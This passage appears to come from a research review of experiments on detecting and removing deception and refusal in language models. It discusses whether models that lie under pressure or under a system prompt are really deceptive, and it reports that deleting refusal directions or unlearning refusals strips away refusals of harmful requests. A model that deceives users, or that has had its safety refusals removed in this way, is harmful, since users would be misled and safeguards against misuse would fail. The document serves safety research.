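### What counts as deception?

All these experiments depend on labels that researchers at Google DeepMind have questioned. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. A system is strategically deceptive when it systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something.

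One difficulty is that a deceptive act may be a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One possible test is whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model that has learned to agree with users may do so without representing what they will believe.

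Another difficulty is roleplay. Tang and Khanna took some of their prompts from MASK, a collection that tests whether models lie under pressure. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt about a secret-service agent hiding a security breach from the president. The model wrote that the facility was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. If the model treats the scene as a story, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

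A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think Gemini may have accepted the new identity, which would make its answers mistaken but not deceptive. Any study that labels an answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says in another context could therefore count such mistakes as lies.

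These objections apply to the removal experiments in different ways. DistilGPT-2 produced false statements on request, so nobody was misled. Qwen3-4B followed an instruction to keep a secret, which Tang and Khanna count as a benign ability that removal should preserve. The models they tested deceived mostly because a system prompt told them to agree with the user. Tang and Khanna also tested the models without that prompt, and counterfactual distillation reduced agreement with users' wrong answers from 8.8% to zero in QwQ and from 16.9% to 3.9% in the DeepSeek model. Obedience to the system prompt therefore can't fully explain the agreement, but agreeing could still be a habit.

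*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a related criticism of studies that give a model a goal that deception serves. Such studies show that the model can choose a deceptive action, but not that it would adopt the goal by itself. A developer who suppressed the features behind this behaviour might only be suppressing the model's ability to follow instructions or play a character. Any damage to the model would then be little evidence of how much damage removing strategic deception would do, and the model might still deceive if it had its own reason to.

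Deception may have no common mechanism to remove. Smith and colleagues compare it to a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may use this tactic often without any component that represents it. If strategic deception also arises from general problem-solving, as the theoretical argument suggests, there would be no deception feature whose connections researchers could count.

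### Refusal spreads across domains

Refusal is easier to label than deception, because researchers can usually see whether a model declined a request. It is also a learned tendency, so removing it can show how far damage spreads from one behaviour to others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, used NPO to stop two models with about 7 billion parameters from refusing requests in a single domain, either cybersecurity or a broader category of dangerous requests they call "safety".

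The table shows each model's MMLU score and the percentage of requests it refused in five of the seven domains the researchers tested. "Repair" means they also trained the model on refusals from the other domains and on harmless text.

| Model and domain unlearned | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity | Medical and legal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 67.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 45.8 | 59.1 |
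| Mistral, cybersecurity | 6.0 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| Mistral, safety | 10.0 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 58.0 |
| Mistral, safety with repair | 69.5 | 40.9 | 56.5 | 94.0 | 26.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen, original | 93.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 41.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 10.0 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 100 | 41.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, safety | 13.0 | 18.3 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 33.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, safety with repair | 55.0 | 16.1 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 37.5 | 70.2 |

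Unlearning safety refusals did far more collateral damage than unlearning cybersecurity refusals. In Mistral, unlearning safety refusals reduced refusals of cybersecurity requests by 85%, compared with 61% in the target domain. Repair fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but recovered less than a third of the loss on bias. MMLU scores hardly changed, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues stopped training before scores on a sample of its subjects fell by more than 3%.

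The researchers also measured activation overlap before unlearning. For each target domain, they found the main direction of the activations at layer 5 and computed its cosine similarity with the activations for requests in other domains. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety requests, while the safety direction overlapped with every other domain. The damage from unlearning followed roughly the same pattern.

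This is some evidence that removing a behavioural tendency does more collateral damage when its representation overlaps widely with others. But the comparison has only two targets, and Mistral's refusals of toxic requests barely changed despite the overlap. In the Qwen comparison, Mushtaq and colleagues trained all the weights to remove safety refusals but only small added matrices to remove cybersecurity refusals, so the difference in damage may come from the training method.

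Removing refusal seems to do little harm to a model's knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) deleted a single refusal direction from six models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points, compared with 0.6 for random directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that deleting such a direction left a model's moral judgements almost unchanged. Only a tenth of the direction's length lay in the part of the activation space that represented moral concepts, so little damage would be expected. Deleting the direction ended refusals of a set of harmful requests in an OLMo model and a Qwen model, but only reduced them from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model.

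Refusal in one domain is therefore entangled much more with refusal in other domains than with general knowledge. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals, but deleting a single direction calculated from all of them suppressed refusal broadly. Unlearning refusals in one domain might weaken this shared component.

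More selective removal is possible. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated 250 features at a time in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating one group reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Ablating another group reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. But this second ablation mostly turned formal refusals into vaguer deflections, and the model disclosed little more than before. Ablating random features had no effect.
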